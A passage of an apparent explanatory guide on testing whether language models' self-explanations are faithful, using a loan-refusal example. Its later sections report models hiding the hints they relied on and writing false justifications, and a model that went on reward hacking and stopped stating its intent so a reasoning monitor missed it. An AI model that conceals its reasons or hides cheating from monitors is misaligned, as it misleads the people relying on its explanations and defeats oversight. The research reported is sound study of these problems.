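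Longer explanations mention more of the words that changed the answer, but also more of the words that didn't. Asking for more or less detail mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. A larger model in the same family makes fewer errors of both kinds.

Whether short or long explanations look more faithful therefore depends on the score. Suppose that 140 of 10,000 inserted words change a model's answer, which is close to the 1.4% that Siegel and colleagues found for Qwen2.5 72B on one dataset. The other figures in this example are invented:

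| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 56 of 140 (40%) | 126 of 140 (90%) |
| Other words mentioned | 493 of 9,860 (5%) | 4,930 of 9,860 (50%) |
| Correlation between influence and mention | 0.18 | 0.09 |

A widely used earlier test counts only the first row, so the long explanations easily score higher. A model could get a perfect score on this test by copying the whole input. The correlation favours the short explanations, because influential words are so rare that it depends mostly on how often the explanations mention irrelevant ones. Siegel and colleagues propose plotting both percentages at every length setting and using the area under the curve as the score. This score runs from 0.5 for explanations that carry no information to 1 for perfect ones. Here it would be about 0.78 for a model that can produce both long and short explanations.

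Siegel and colleagues found that models that were better at the tasks also gave more faithful explanations on all of their measures, but they warn against reading too much into this. The tasks were common-sense questions, where the reason a person would give is usually also the reason that produces the right answer. A larger model may therefore score better because its decisions resemble human ones, and not because it explains them more faithfully. This makes the trend weak evidence that better models would give faithful explanations in cases such as the loan decisions that changed with an applicant's religion.

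For the lender, a short explanation names only one factor, so a test can refute it. What an explanation leaves out is more informative than what it includes, and it is nearly impossible to show that a long one listing income, employment, the missed payment and the tone of the letter has left something out.

### Critique and revision

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tried to get better explanations from a model without retraining it. The model answers, explains its answer in about two short sentences, receives feedback and rewrites the explanation, for up to three rounds. In one version it writes its own critique, after a prompt that asks whether the explanation reflects its actual reasoning and what is missing. In another, the feedback is a list of the five input words that mattered most. The model can pick these words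 itself, or the researchers can compute them from its internals. For the loan, the second version might use these two prompts:

> You refused this application. Rank its entries by how much each one contributed to your decision.

> Here is your explanation, and here are the most important entries. If the explanation leaves any of them out, rewrite it to include them. Keep it about the same length.

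The researchers used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three reasoning datasets and inserted words as Siegel and colleagues did. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if an inserted word changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention the word.

| Explanation after three rounds | Unfaithful |
|---|---|
| First explanation, no revision | 54.8% |
| Most typical of 20 sampled explanations | 49.7% |
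| Revised after the model's own written critique | 47.6% |
| Revised with five words the model picked | 37.2% |
| Revised with five words from its attention weights | 36.0% |

Someone who can only query the model can use the model's own word list, which worked almost as well as lists computed from its internals. Most of the improvement came in the first round, after which the rate with the model's own words was 39.0%.

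Wang and Atanasova's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the models can refine their explanations to reflect their actual reasoning, because their test ignores mentions of words that had no effect. A prompt that tells the model to work more input words into its explanation will improve the score even if some of those words are irrelevant. Explanations also grew longer with each round as the unfaithfulness rate fell. Length can't fully explain the improvement, since written critiques produced the longest explanations but a smaller improvement. But without a count of the irrelevant words mentioned, nobody can tell how much of the gain is real.

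In the loan example, the model might rank income first, the missed payment second and years in the job third. It could then write "Refused because the income is low, there is a missed payment and the job is recent." This text names every factor in the ranking, so it would pass a test for omissions. But it still gives the missed payment as a reason, and the model's own ranking only repeats that claim.

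### Training on measured behaviour

A more direct remedy is to train a model on explanations built from its own measured behaviour instead of human reasons. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) did this in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They used the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Tulu 2, an open model, on three tasks: judging the sentiment of short posts, classifying sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, and sorting news by topic.

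To build a training example, they first recorded the model's prediction for a text and its probability. They then replaced each word in turn with a "redacted" marker and measured how far that probability fell. The word with the largest fall became the basis for an explanation in one of three styles. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, these were:

- naming the word: "hate"
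- the text with that word blanked out
- the text with that word replaced so as to change the label: "I love waking up early"

Training used 50,000 such examples and 10,000 of the model's original instruction examples, which helped it retain its other skills. The researchers then asked each trained model for explanations on about 5,000 new texts per task. They edited each text as its explanation indicated and counted how often the prediction changed. The results for the larger model, before and after training, were:

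| Style | Sentiment | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Change it | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, the score rose in 15 of 18 settings. Training on the tasks' correct labels brought no comparable gain, so the improvement came from the explanations. Most explanations still failed the test, partly because changing one word often isn't enough to change a prediction. Even the explanations that Doi and colleagues built for training on the sentiment task passed only 30% to 44% of the time.

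The improvement carried over to other styles. On sentiment, the larger model trained only to name words also became better at blanking them out and at rewriting a text to change its label. This may be because all three styles start from finding the same influential word. The improvement carried over less well to new tasks. After training on sentiment, the word-naming score rose by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news topics, but the other two styles did poorly on tasks outside their training. When the larger model could use any number of words, its word-naming score on sentiment still rose from 23.4% to 43.5%.

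For a lender, the method has two drawbacks. First, it trains the model to give one word, but A's refusal under the original rule depends on both income and years in the job. The method would keep only the entry that produced the larger fall. Second, training changes the model. After the larger model learned to name words, its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics and from 81.4% to 65.3% on sentence pairs. Doi and colleagues consider the remaining accuracy sufficient for their tests, but the trained model explains its own decisions, not the original model's decision about A. Li and colleagues instead leave the target model unchanged and train a separate copy to explain it. Both approaches require the ability to train the model, so query access is not enough.

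Richer explanations are harder to train. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well a simulator (a person or program) can use it to predict the model's outputs. By this standard, "I refuse any application with a missed payment" is a good explanation if it is true, however harsh the policy. But training has not reliably produced explanations that pass such a test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models, one of them very large, to explain unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific and often wrong claims about which changes would alter the output.

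### Reasons as prompt examples

Written reasons also serve as teaching material inside prompts, and this use can be mistaken for evidence that they are faithful. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, gave four language models six solved examples before each question, with or without a reason attached to each. People, the model being tested or an outside model wrote the reasons. The table shows average accuracy when the researchers picked the examples at random:

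| Task | No reasons | Model's own | GPT-4o-mini's | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 79.1% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 77.3% |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 72.4% | 71.1% | 70.1% | 72.6% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | 80.1% | none available |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 87.7% | 90.0% | none available |
| Judging causes | 61.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% | none available |
| School mathematics | 72.4% | 69.0% | 76.8% | none available |

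The outside model's reasons were usually the most helpful, and a model's own reasons lowered its accuracy on four of the six tasks. But all of these reasons, including the model's own, justified the correct answer to a question the model had originally got wrong. Like the reasons in e-SNLI, they explain the right label rather than the model's prediction.

Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether more faithful reasons make better examples. They scored each self-written reason with two published tests and chose the examples with the highest scores. Accuracy rose by only about 1 percentage point on average with either test. Choosing the lowest scores on the second test lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on average, but only because of a 38-point fall in mathematics. Across the other five tasks, the reasons that this test rated least faithful gave accuracy almost 3 points higher than random ones.

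The two tests also disagreed in about half of cases on whether a reason was faithful. This may be partly because the researchers counted only the top quarter of scores on the first test as faithful. If the second test passed three quarters of the reasons, the two would have to disagree on at least half.

Examples with reasons can also shape a model's explanations. Siegel and colleagues found that models shown human explanations wrote explanations closer to them in length, and so mentioned more or fewer factors. If the lender shows its model six past refusals that each cite a missed payment, the model may well cite A's missed payment too. An explainer who uses such examples to show the desired format should vary the reasons in them, and should put them only in the follow-up question because they can also change the decision.

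## Testing a text explanation

The lender has a sentence from its model, "Refused because of the missed payment", and wants to know whether it is true. Given the follow-up prompt, the sentence means that the model would not have refused A without the missed payment.

### Editing the application

Suppose the language model mostly follows the lender's original rule, with an occasional stray answer. The explainer runs four versions of A's application 20 times each and gets these invented results:

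| Version | Income | Years in job | Missed payments | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 28 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Missed payment cleared | 28 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| One more year in the job | 28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly higher income | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Clearing the missed payment does not change the refusal, so the stated reason did not affect the decision. Either changing the years from 1 to 2 or raising the income to 30 reverses the decision, but the explanation mentions neither factor.

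The omission is harder to find than the inert reason. The explainer can refute a stated reason with one edit, because it is clear what to change. To find an omission, the explainer has to change things that the explanation doesn't mention. The form has only three entries, but A's covering letter may have hundreds of words, and nobody can try every change to it.

The edit also has to match the claim. If the sentence meant that one missed payment is enough to cause a refusal, the explainer should add one missed payment to a strong application, such as one with an income of 50 and 5 years in the job. The model approves that applicant, so the sentence is false on this reading too.

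Applicant D shows what goes wrong with a mismatched edit, because the rule refuses D on both of its grounds. If an explainer cleared only D's 3 missed payments, the model would still refuse, and the explainer would conclude that the missed payments had no effect, although they are enough for a refusal by themselves. The right test is to raise D's income and years first, confirm that the model still refuses, and then clear the missed payments.

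### Supplying what the model called missing

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a similar check on questions with several candidate answers, each with a short profile. The model chose a candidate, then named one it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B's stated reason for ruling out a film was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving the year of the death. The sentence didn't have to be true, because the stated reason was only that the fact was missing. When asked again, the model chose that film and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an unrelated sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice.

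Across 387 such items and three small open models, the named fact moved the choice more often than the unrelated sentence. Among items where only one of the two sentences worked, it was the named fact 3.57 times as often as the unrelated sentence. But the difference wasn't statistically significant with three other models, or with the original three when the questions had six candidates instead of four.

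In the six-candidate runs, the unrelated sentence also changed the model's choice, and it did so more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than when he added it to one the model hadn't mentioned. So when an explainer adds a missing fact and the answer changes, any extra text in that place might have had the same effect. To check, the explainer can also make an irrelevant edit of the same size. For each real entry tested in the loan example, the explainer could separately change A's application number.

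Some reasons can be shown to be false without editing the input. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing.

### Inserting words

A passage of text allows too many edits to try them all, so in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to change the model's prediction by inserting a few words into the input. They also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. If the prediction changed and the new explanation contained none of the inserted words, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

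One input paired a description of a man in a black suit with the statement "A tall person in a suit". The model predicted "neutral" for whether the statement followed from the description. After the editor changed the statement to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model predicted "contradiction" and generated the explanation "A man is not a tall person", which does not mention blue.

The researchers tested four designs of a small model, which they had trained on human explanations. These are the results for the design with the most unfaithful explanations on each dataset:

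| Task | Some insertion changed the prediction | Explanation then left it out | Both, as a share of all test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| Common-sense questions | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| Spotting the nonsensical sentence | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |

The last column is the product of the other two, so it depends on how hard the researchers searched for insertions that work. Each method tried four positions and four candidates at each, and a longer search would probably have found more. The figures therefore don't measure how often the model's explanations are unfaithful, and a low figure might only reflect a poor search. An insertion can also work indirectly. "Blue" might have made the model give more weight to "tall", in which case the explanation was partly right. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not measure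 them.

Their second test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model makes the same prediction. In one example, a model predicted that people talking outside a building were not necessarily having a chat before work, and its explanation was that talking doesn't mean having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the same model predicted that the second followed from the first. Up to 40% of explanations failed the test on the nonsensical-sentence task, but under 10% failed on sentence pairs, where the researchers could build a new input for fewer than half of the cases. For A, the equivalent is the strong application with one missed payment, which shares the weakness that someone has to decide how to fill in everything the explanation doesn't mention.

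Counting only changed predictions is a crude way to measure influence. An insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the prediction, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, measure the whole shift:

shift = ½ × the sum, over all answers, of |probability after − probability before|

Suppose the lender's model gives A a 90% chance of refusal, 6% of referral and 4% of approval. After the explainer inserts "permanent" before "contract" in the letter, the chances are 30%, 66% and 4%. The shift is ½ × (0.60 + 0.60 + 0), or 0.60. An explainer who can't see the probabilities can estimate them by running the model repeatedly, which takes more computation.

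The score is the correlation between the size of each shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It can rank explanations very differently from the earlier test, as these results for Llama 2 70B show:

| Task | Influential insertions left out (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
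| Spotting the nonsensical sentence | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The common-sense explanations look best in the first column and worst in the second. They repeated large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words mattered. The model wrote all of these explanations after answering. When it wrote them before answering, the correlation fell to 0.304 on sentence pairs and rose to 0.238 on nonsensical sentences, so the order had no consistent effect.

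Both scores check only whether a word appears in the explanation. When Siegel and colleagues inserted "joyous" before "horses", Llama 2's explanation was that the horses "are joyous, so they are not scrawny". Both scores count this as a mention, although the reason makes no sense.

### Changing a whole concept

Word insertions test the explanation of the edited input, which may differ from the explanation the user received for the original. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and tests larger units, called concepts, such as a person's age or wealth. In its opening example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. The model chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The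 explanations cited age, skills and character, but none mentioned gender.

In the full method, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes new versions of it, each with one concept changed or removed. The model being explained answers each version 50 times. For each concept, the researchers then estimate how far the answers shift when it changes and how often the explanations imply that it mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two estimates.

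In the loan example, changing A's income or years in the job reverses the decision, but changing the missed payment does not, so the three concepts have effects of 1, 1 and 0. If every explanation cites only the missed payment, the mention rates are 0, 0 and 1, and their correlation with the effects is −1, the worst possible score.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges are 90% credible intervals, which means that the true score has a 90% probability of lying within them under the researchers' statistical model:

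| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models. The results for individual concepts are more useful. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64.

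GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and blamed the question's ambiguity. Removing the men's wealth made the question no clearer, but the model then often chose the man who had asked for help. Ambiguity therefore can't fully explain its caution. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training leads the model to avoid judging people when it knows their social group. On a medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, although this affected its answer more than any other concept. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect.

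This method comes closest to what the lender needs, because it tests explanations of the original input and finds stated reasons that had no effect as well as influential ones left out. But it covers only the concepts that the second model lists, and it changes them one at a time, so it would miss both grounds for refusing D.

### Planting a hint

In a planted-hint test, the explainer adds an influence to the input, so they already know what the explanation should mention and don't have to find it by trying different edits. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave language models questions containing something that biased their answers, and found that the models' reasoning could leave out the bias and justify the biased answer on other grounds.

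The tester asks the model a question and records the answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, the tester checks whether its explanation mentions the hint. For example, the lender could add "The branch manager has already recommended approval" to an application that the model refuses. If the model then approves it and writes only about the applicant's prospects, the explanation has omitted what changed the decision.

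In April 2025, Anthropic reported such a test of two models that reason at length before answering. Some hints were neutral, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

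Anthropic also trained models in an environment that rewarded wrong answers if they matched a hint. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead.

Other researchers have measured very different rates for the same model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In *Lie to Me* (2026), R1 averaged 67% across five kinds of hint. The studies used different hints, and rates vary so much by hint that a single percentage for a model means little without a description of the hints used. In *Lie to Me*, for example, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96% of the hints that involved the grader,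 but 24% of those that tested whether it would go along with the user.

Judging whether a text mentions the hint is another source of error. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. When most texts don't mention the hint, a judge can be right about most texts and still miss most of the ones that do.

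Anthropic describes its scenarios as somewhat contrived. The models could often answer the multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, and Anthropic suggests that on harder tasks a model may be unable to hide what it relies on. A low score is a reason to doubt the model's explanations in general, but it doesn't show whether the sentence about A is true, because nobody planted a hint in A's application.

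### Asking the question both ways round

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for false reasoning without planting a bias in the prompts. They separately asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" If X and Y differ in size, a model that answers no to both has contradicted itself, so at least one of its justifications must be wrong.

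When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs. One response correctly explained that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model again answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time its explanation was that the two places are too far apart for "south of" to mean anything.

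The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and ran each question 10 times on 15 models. They counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no, by at least 5 points, over the whole group of similar questions.
- The question that it got wrong more often was one where that lean led to the wrong answer.

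The second and third conditions filter out pairs where the model didn't know a fact. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of pairs that met the conditions, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only 2 such pairs (0.04%) with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, and a slightly higher rate with a limit of 64,000. In some cases, it declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit but invented reasons for an answer under the higher one.

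When the researchers ran the eight models with the lowest rates 100 times per question, 76% of the pairs on average still met the conditions, so chance doesn't explain most of them. The wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and the model may then really reason from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. As evidence against it, they report that the lean can be partly predicted from the model's internal activations before the reasoning begins, though an outsider without access to the activations can't repeat that check.

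The best models' low failure rates on the paired test don't conflict with how rarely models mention hints. The test detects only reasons that change when the question is reversed. A model that always prefers the same applicant for a reason it never states would give consistent answers and pass.

To use this test, the lender needs to compare A with someone like applicant B, who matches A in every respect except for having 5 years in the job. The explainer could ask "Is A a better risk than B?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is B a better risk than A?" Suppose the model answers "No, A has a missed payment" and "No, B has a missed payment". Each reason is plausible and true, but the two answers can't both be right. The missed payment can't explain a preference between two people who both have one.

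### Whether an omission makes a text unfaithful

In a paper presented at a major language-processing conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava argue that planted-hint tests wrongly count incomplete texts as unfaithful. A model's computation involves many interacting influences, and any description in ordinary language has to leave some out. Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the reasoning texts that followed a hint did not mention it. They then applied other tests to the texts that had failed.

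One of these tests replaces the whole reasoning text with "..." and asks for the answer again. If the answer changes, it depended on the text. By this standard, over 20% of the failed texts were faithful in many of the settings, and 60% in one setting. Another test, which requires access to the weights, trains the model to forget one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the testable texts passed.

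These results are compatible with the planted-hint results, because replacing the text tests causal faithfulness and planting a hint tests explanatory faithfulness. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short after each sentence to see whether the answer was already fixed, and they warn that reasoning can affect the answer and still be unfaithful. If the manager's recommendation leads the model to write a glowing account of A's letter, and the approval depends on that account, replacing the account with "..." would change the answer, but the account would still mislead a reader who wanted to know why the model approved A.

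Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. They combined prompts with and without the hint with reasoning that the model had written with and without it:

direct effect = p(hint in the prompt, reasoning written without it) − p(no hint, reasoning written without it)

indirect effect = p(no hint in the prompt, reasoning written with it) − p(no hint, reasoning written without it)

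Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, and none of the reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose the lender's model has a 10% probability of approving an applicant when it sees no recommendation and reasons as usual. Adding the recommendation but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 35%, so the direct effect is 25 points. Removing the recommendation but inserting the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 10% to 45%, so the indirect effect is 35 points. For the hint from a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, so the hint had shaped the reasoning even where the reasoning didn't mention it. The test requires a service that accepts inserted reasoning and reports probabilities, and not every commercial provider offers both.

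Their remaining evidence is weaker. They sampled many reasoning texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts mentions the hint. For the professor's hint, this reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 texts, which they take as a sign that the model's texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the chance of at least one success rises with k whenever a single text has any chance of success. If each text independently mentioned the hint 13% of the time, the chance for 16 texts would be:

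1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 ≈ 0.89

So we would expect a figure near 90% if about seven in eight texts left the hint out. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the chance hardly rose for two other kinds of hint, whereas occasional luck would have raised it for all of them. But the chance would also hardly rise if each text were very unlikely to mention the hint, so the pattern doesn't settle the question. The 90% figure also depends on taking the best of 16 explanations, while a refused applicant receives only one.

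Their main point, that an omission doesn't show that the rest of the text is false, still holds. The lender would need to fix the two faults differently. If A's text had named only the income, it would be incomplete but true, and A could act on it. The text that names only the missed payment is worse, because A could clear the payment, reapply and be refused again.

### Objections to testing self-explanations at all

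Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that many of these tests measure only a model's self-consistency, not the faithfulness of its explanations, because they compare some of the model's outputs with others. One response is to check explanations against the model's internals, as NeuroFaith does, but this requires more than query access. The objection is much weaker when an explanation claims only that the prediction depends on certain inputs, because changing those inputs tests that claim directly.

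A July 2026 position paper by Herrewijnen and colleagues goes further and argues that existing tests don't suit self-explanations. Besides their point that a language model can't observe its own processing, they argue that the tests rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified and that language models violate:

- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. A single language model can break this rule by itself, because its answers and explanations vary between runs.
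- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs does so by similar reasoning. Removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike to the model.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A language model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some still predict a sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses one.

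They add that texts rewritten by a language model may contain hidden patterns that the explained model responds to.

The explainer can deal with much of this by designing the test better. They can repeat runs to measure the variation, make irrelevant edits to measure how sensitive the model is to any change at all, and change several entries together in cases like D's, where the contributions aren't independent. The problem of ignored input strengthens the test for inert reasons, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. If a text attributes a prediction to certain words and removing them doesn't change the prediction, the text is wrong about those words.

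A model's explanation can be true even if the model can't observe its own processing and has no reliable way of producing explanations. If the model had written "Refused because the income is low and the job is recent", the edits to A's application would have supported that explanation, even if the model had only guessed.

Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to use self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, or as plain-language versions of other explanations. They also hold that it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation, so anyone who wants to act on a self-explanation still has to test whether it is faithful.

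### When training shapes the text

A written reason is also less informative if the model was penalised during training for what its reasons revealed. Landymore's *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* reports an example that OpenAI's researchers found in 2025. A second model monitored the written reasoning of a model in training, which often announced its plans with phrases such as "Let's hack". After the researchers penalised such statements, the model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention, so the monitor could no longer detect it. The researchers advised other developers of reasoning models not to apply such strong pressure directly to the written reasoning.

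Seeing a model's reasoning can make a checker worse at catching violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference or said how many records the comparison covered.

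Training that penalises stated reasons makes a model mention the hint less often in a planted-hint test. A reader may take the lower rate as evidence about the hint's influence when it partly reflects the penalty. Such training can't change the result of clearing A's missed payment, because that test compares decisions and uses the text only to choose the edit. Customers rarely know how a provider trained its model, so the lender should give more weight to results from the edited applications than to any further explanation from the model.

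## Finding the nearest examples

The lender can show applicant A how the model treated similar applicants, rather than give A a reason. These examples record what the model did, so they can't contain an invented reason. But the explainer decides which applicants count as similar and which of them A sees, and either choice can hide what the refusal depended on.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a pool of inputs, each with the explained model's own output.
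2. Choose a distance, which says how far apart two inputs are.
3. Measure the distance from the input being explained to every input in the pool, and sort the pool by it.
4. Select a few inputs from the sorted pool.
5. Show them beside the original input, with the model's output on each.

Suppose the pool holds four applicants. Gower's distance sorts them by how close they are to A, who has an income of 28, 1 year in the job and 1 missed payment:

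| Income | Years in job | Missed payments | Model's output | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 1 | refused | 0.003 |
| 31 | 1 | 1 | approved | 0.010 |
| 29 | 0 | 1 | refused | 0.037 |
| 28 | 1 | 2 | refused | 0.067 |

The two nearest applicants differ from A only in income. The model refused the one with 27 and approved the one with 31, so a reader can tell that the decision changes somewhere between A's income of 28 and 31. If the lender showed only refusals, A would see three people with incomes from 27 to 29 and have no sign that a slightly higher income would have been enough for approval.

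### Building the pool

The pool should record the model's answer for each applicant, not the other answers that a lender's files often contain, such as a loan officer's decision or whether the borrower repaid. Suppose a loan officer had approved the applicant with an income of 27, and the pool recorded that approval instead of the model's refusal. A would then see approvals at 27 and 31, and refusals only for people with less time in the job or more missed payments. A would conclude that income had nothing to do with the refusal.

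Correct labels help answer a different question, which is how the model learned what it did. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes an image classifier that mistook a handwritten 6 for a 0. The most similar training images looked like 6s but were labeled 0, which explains the mistake because the classifier had learned from those images and labels. Someone with only query access usually doesn't know what the model learned from, so they can't use the labels in the lender's files to explain how it learned.

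The stored outputs must also come from the same model, prompt and settings as the decision on A. If outputs vary between runs, the pool must include how often each one occurred. If the provider has replaced the model since the outputs were stored, the pool only reflects the old model's behavior.

Any selection of examples is limited by the pool it comes from. None of the four applicants in the pool has spent more than 1 year in the job, so no choice among them could show that 2 years would have been enough. Adding applicant B, whom the model approved with 5 years in the job, would fill this gap. But B's distance from A is 0.133, the largest of the five, so a lender who showed only the nearest three would leave B out.

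### Choosing a distance

For covering letters and other texts, the simplest distance counts shared words. BM25, a formula that search engines use, raises a stored text's score for each word it shares with the query, and raises it more for rare words. It takes little compute, and a reader can see why two letters matched. But it misses paraphrases, and it gives a high score to two letters that differ only in the word "not". Search engines often discard such common words. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) kept them when they used BM25 on grammar in *Under the Influence*, because some of their test sentences differed only in such words.

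Sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can match texts that say the same thing in different words. But they come from a separate network and contain no information about the model being explained, which may treat two texts alike for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, show how much this can matter. They trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence implies another. Classifiers trained for this task often say yes just because the second sentence reuses words from the first. The researchers took cases where their classifier had wrongly said yes and retrieved training pairs to explain them. Examples that expose the shortcut should themselves have a lot of word overlap between their two sentences:

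| How the example was chosen | Word overlap in the top example |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.40 |
| Sentence embeddings (cosine similarity) | 0.38 |
| The classifier's own activations (cosine similarity) | 0.56 |
| Gradients | 0.43 |
| Gradients, ignoring their size | 0.55 |

Sentence embeddings did no better than chance. A reader would have seen pairs with a similar meaning and had no reason to suspect the shortcut. Activations revealed the shortcut because they come from the network that was using it.

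Comparing activations or gradients requires access to the model's internals. Two inputs have similar gradients if training on either would push the weights in a similar direction. Influence functions estimate how the prediction would change if the developers had left out a particular training example, but they are slow to compute. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed them over five layers of a 2018-era model, one prediction took about 5 minutes, while comparing activations took less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

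Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the right training text. They trained pairs of small language models, one on a full text collection and the other on the same collection without the sentences that showed a chosen grammatical pattern or stated a chosen fact. They checked whether the full model's influence scores picked out the removed sentences. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the property, the model's size and the method. They also cite earlier studies in which plain word overlap found the training passages behind a fact better than gradient methods did. So even with full access to a model, the measure that takes the most computation may not be the best way to find the nearest examples.

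In a table, it is hard to decide how much each column should count. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, argues that default distances are rarely meaningful, because features differ in importance and one feature can make another irrelevant. Under the lender's rule, for example, income stops mattering once an applicant has 2 missed payments. Gower's distance doesn't account for such effects and gives all three entries the same weight.

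### Twin systems

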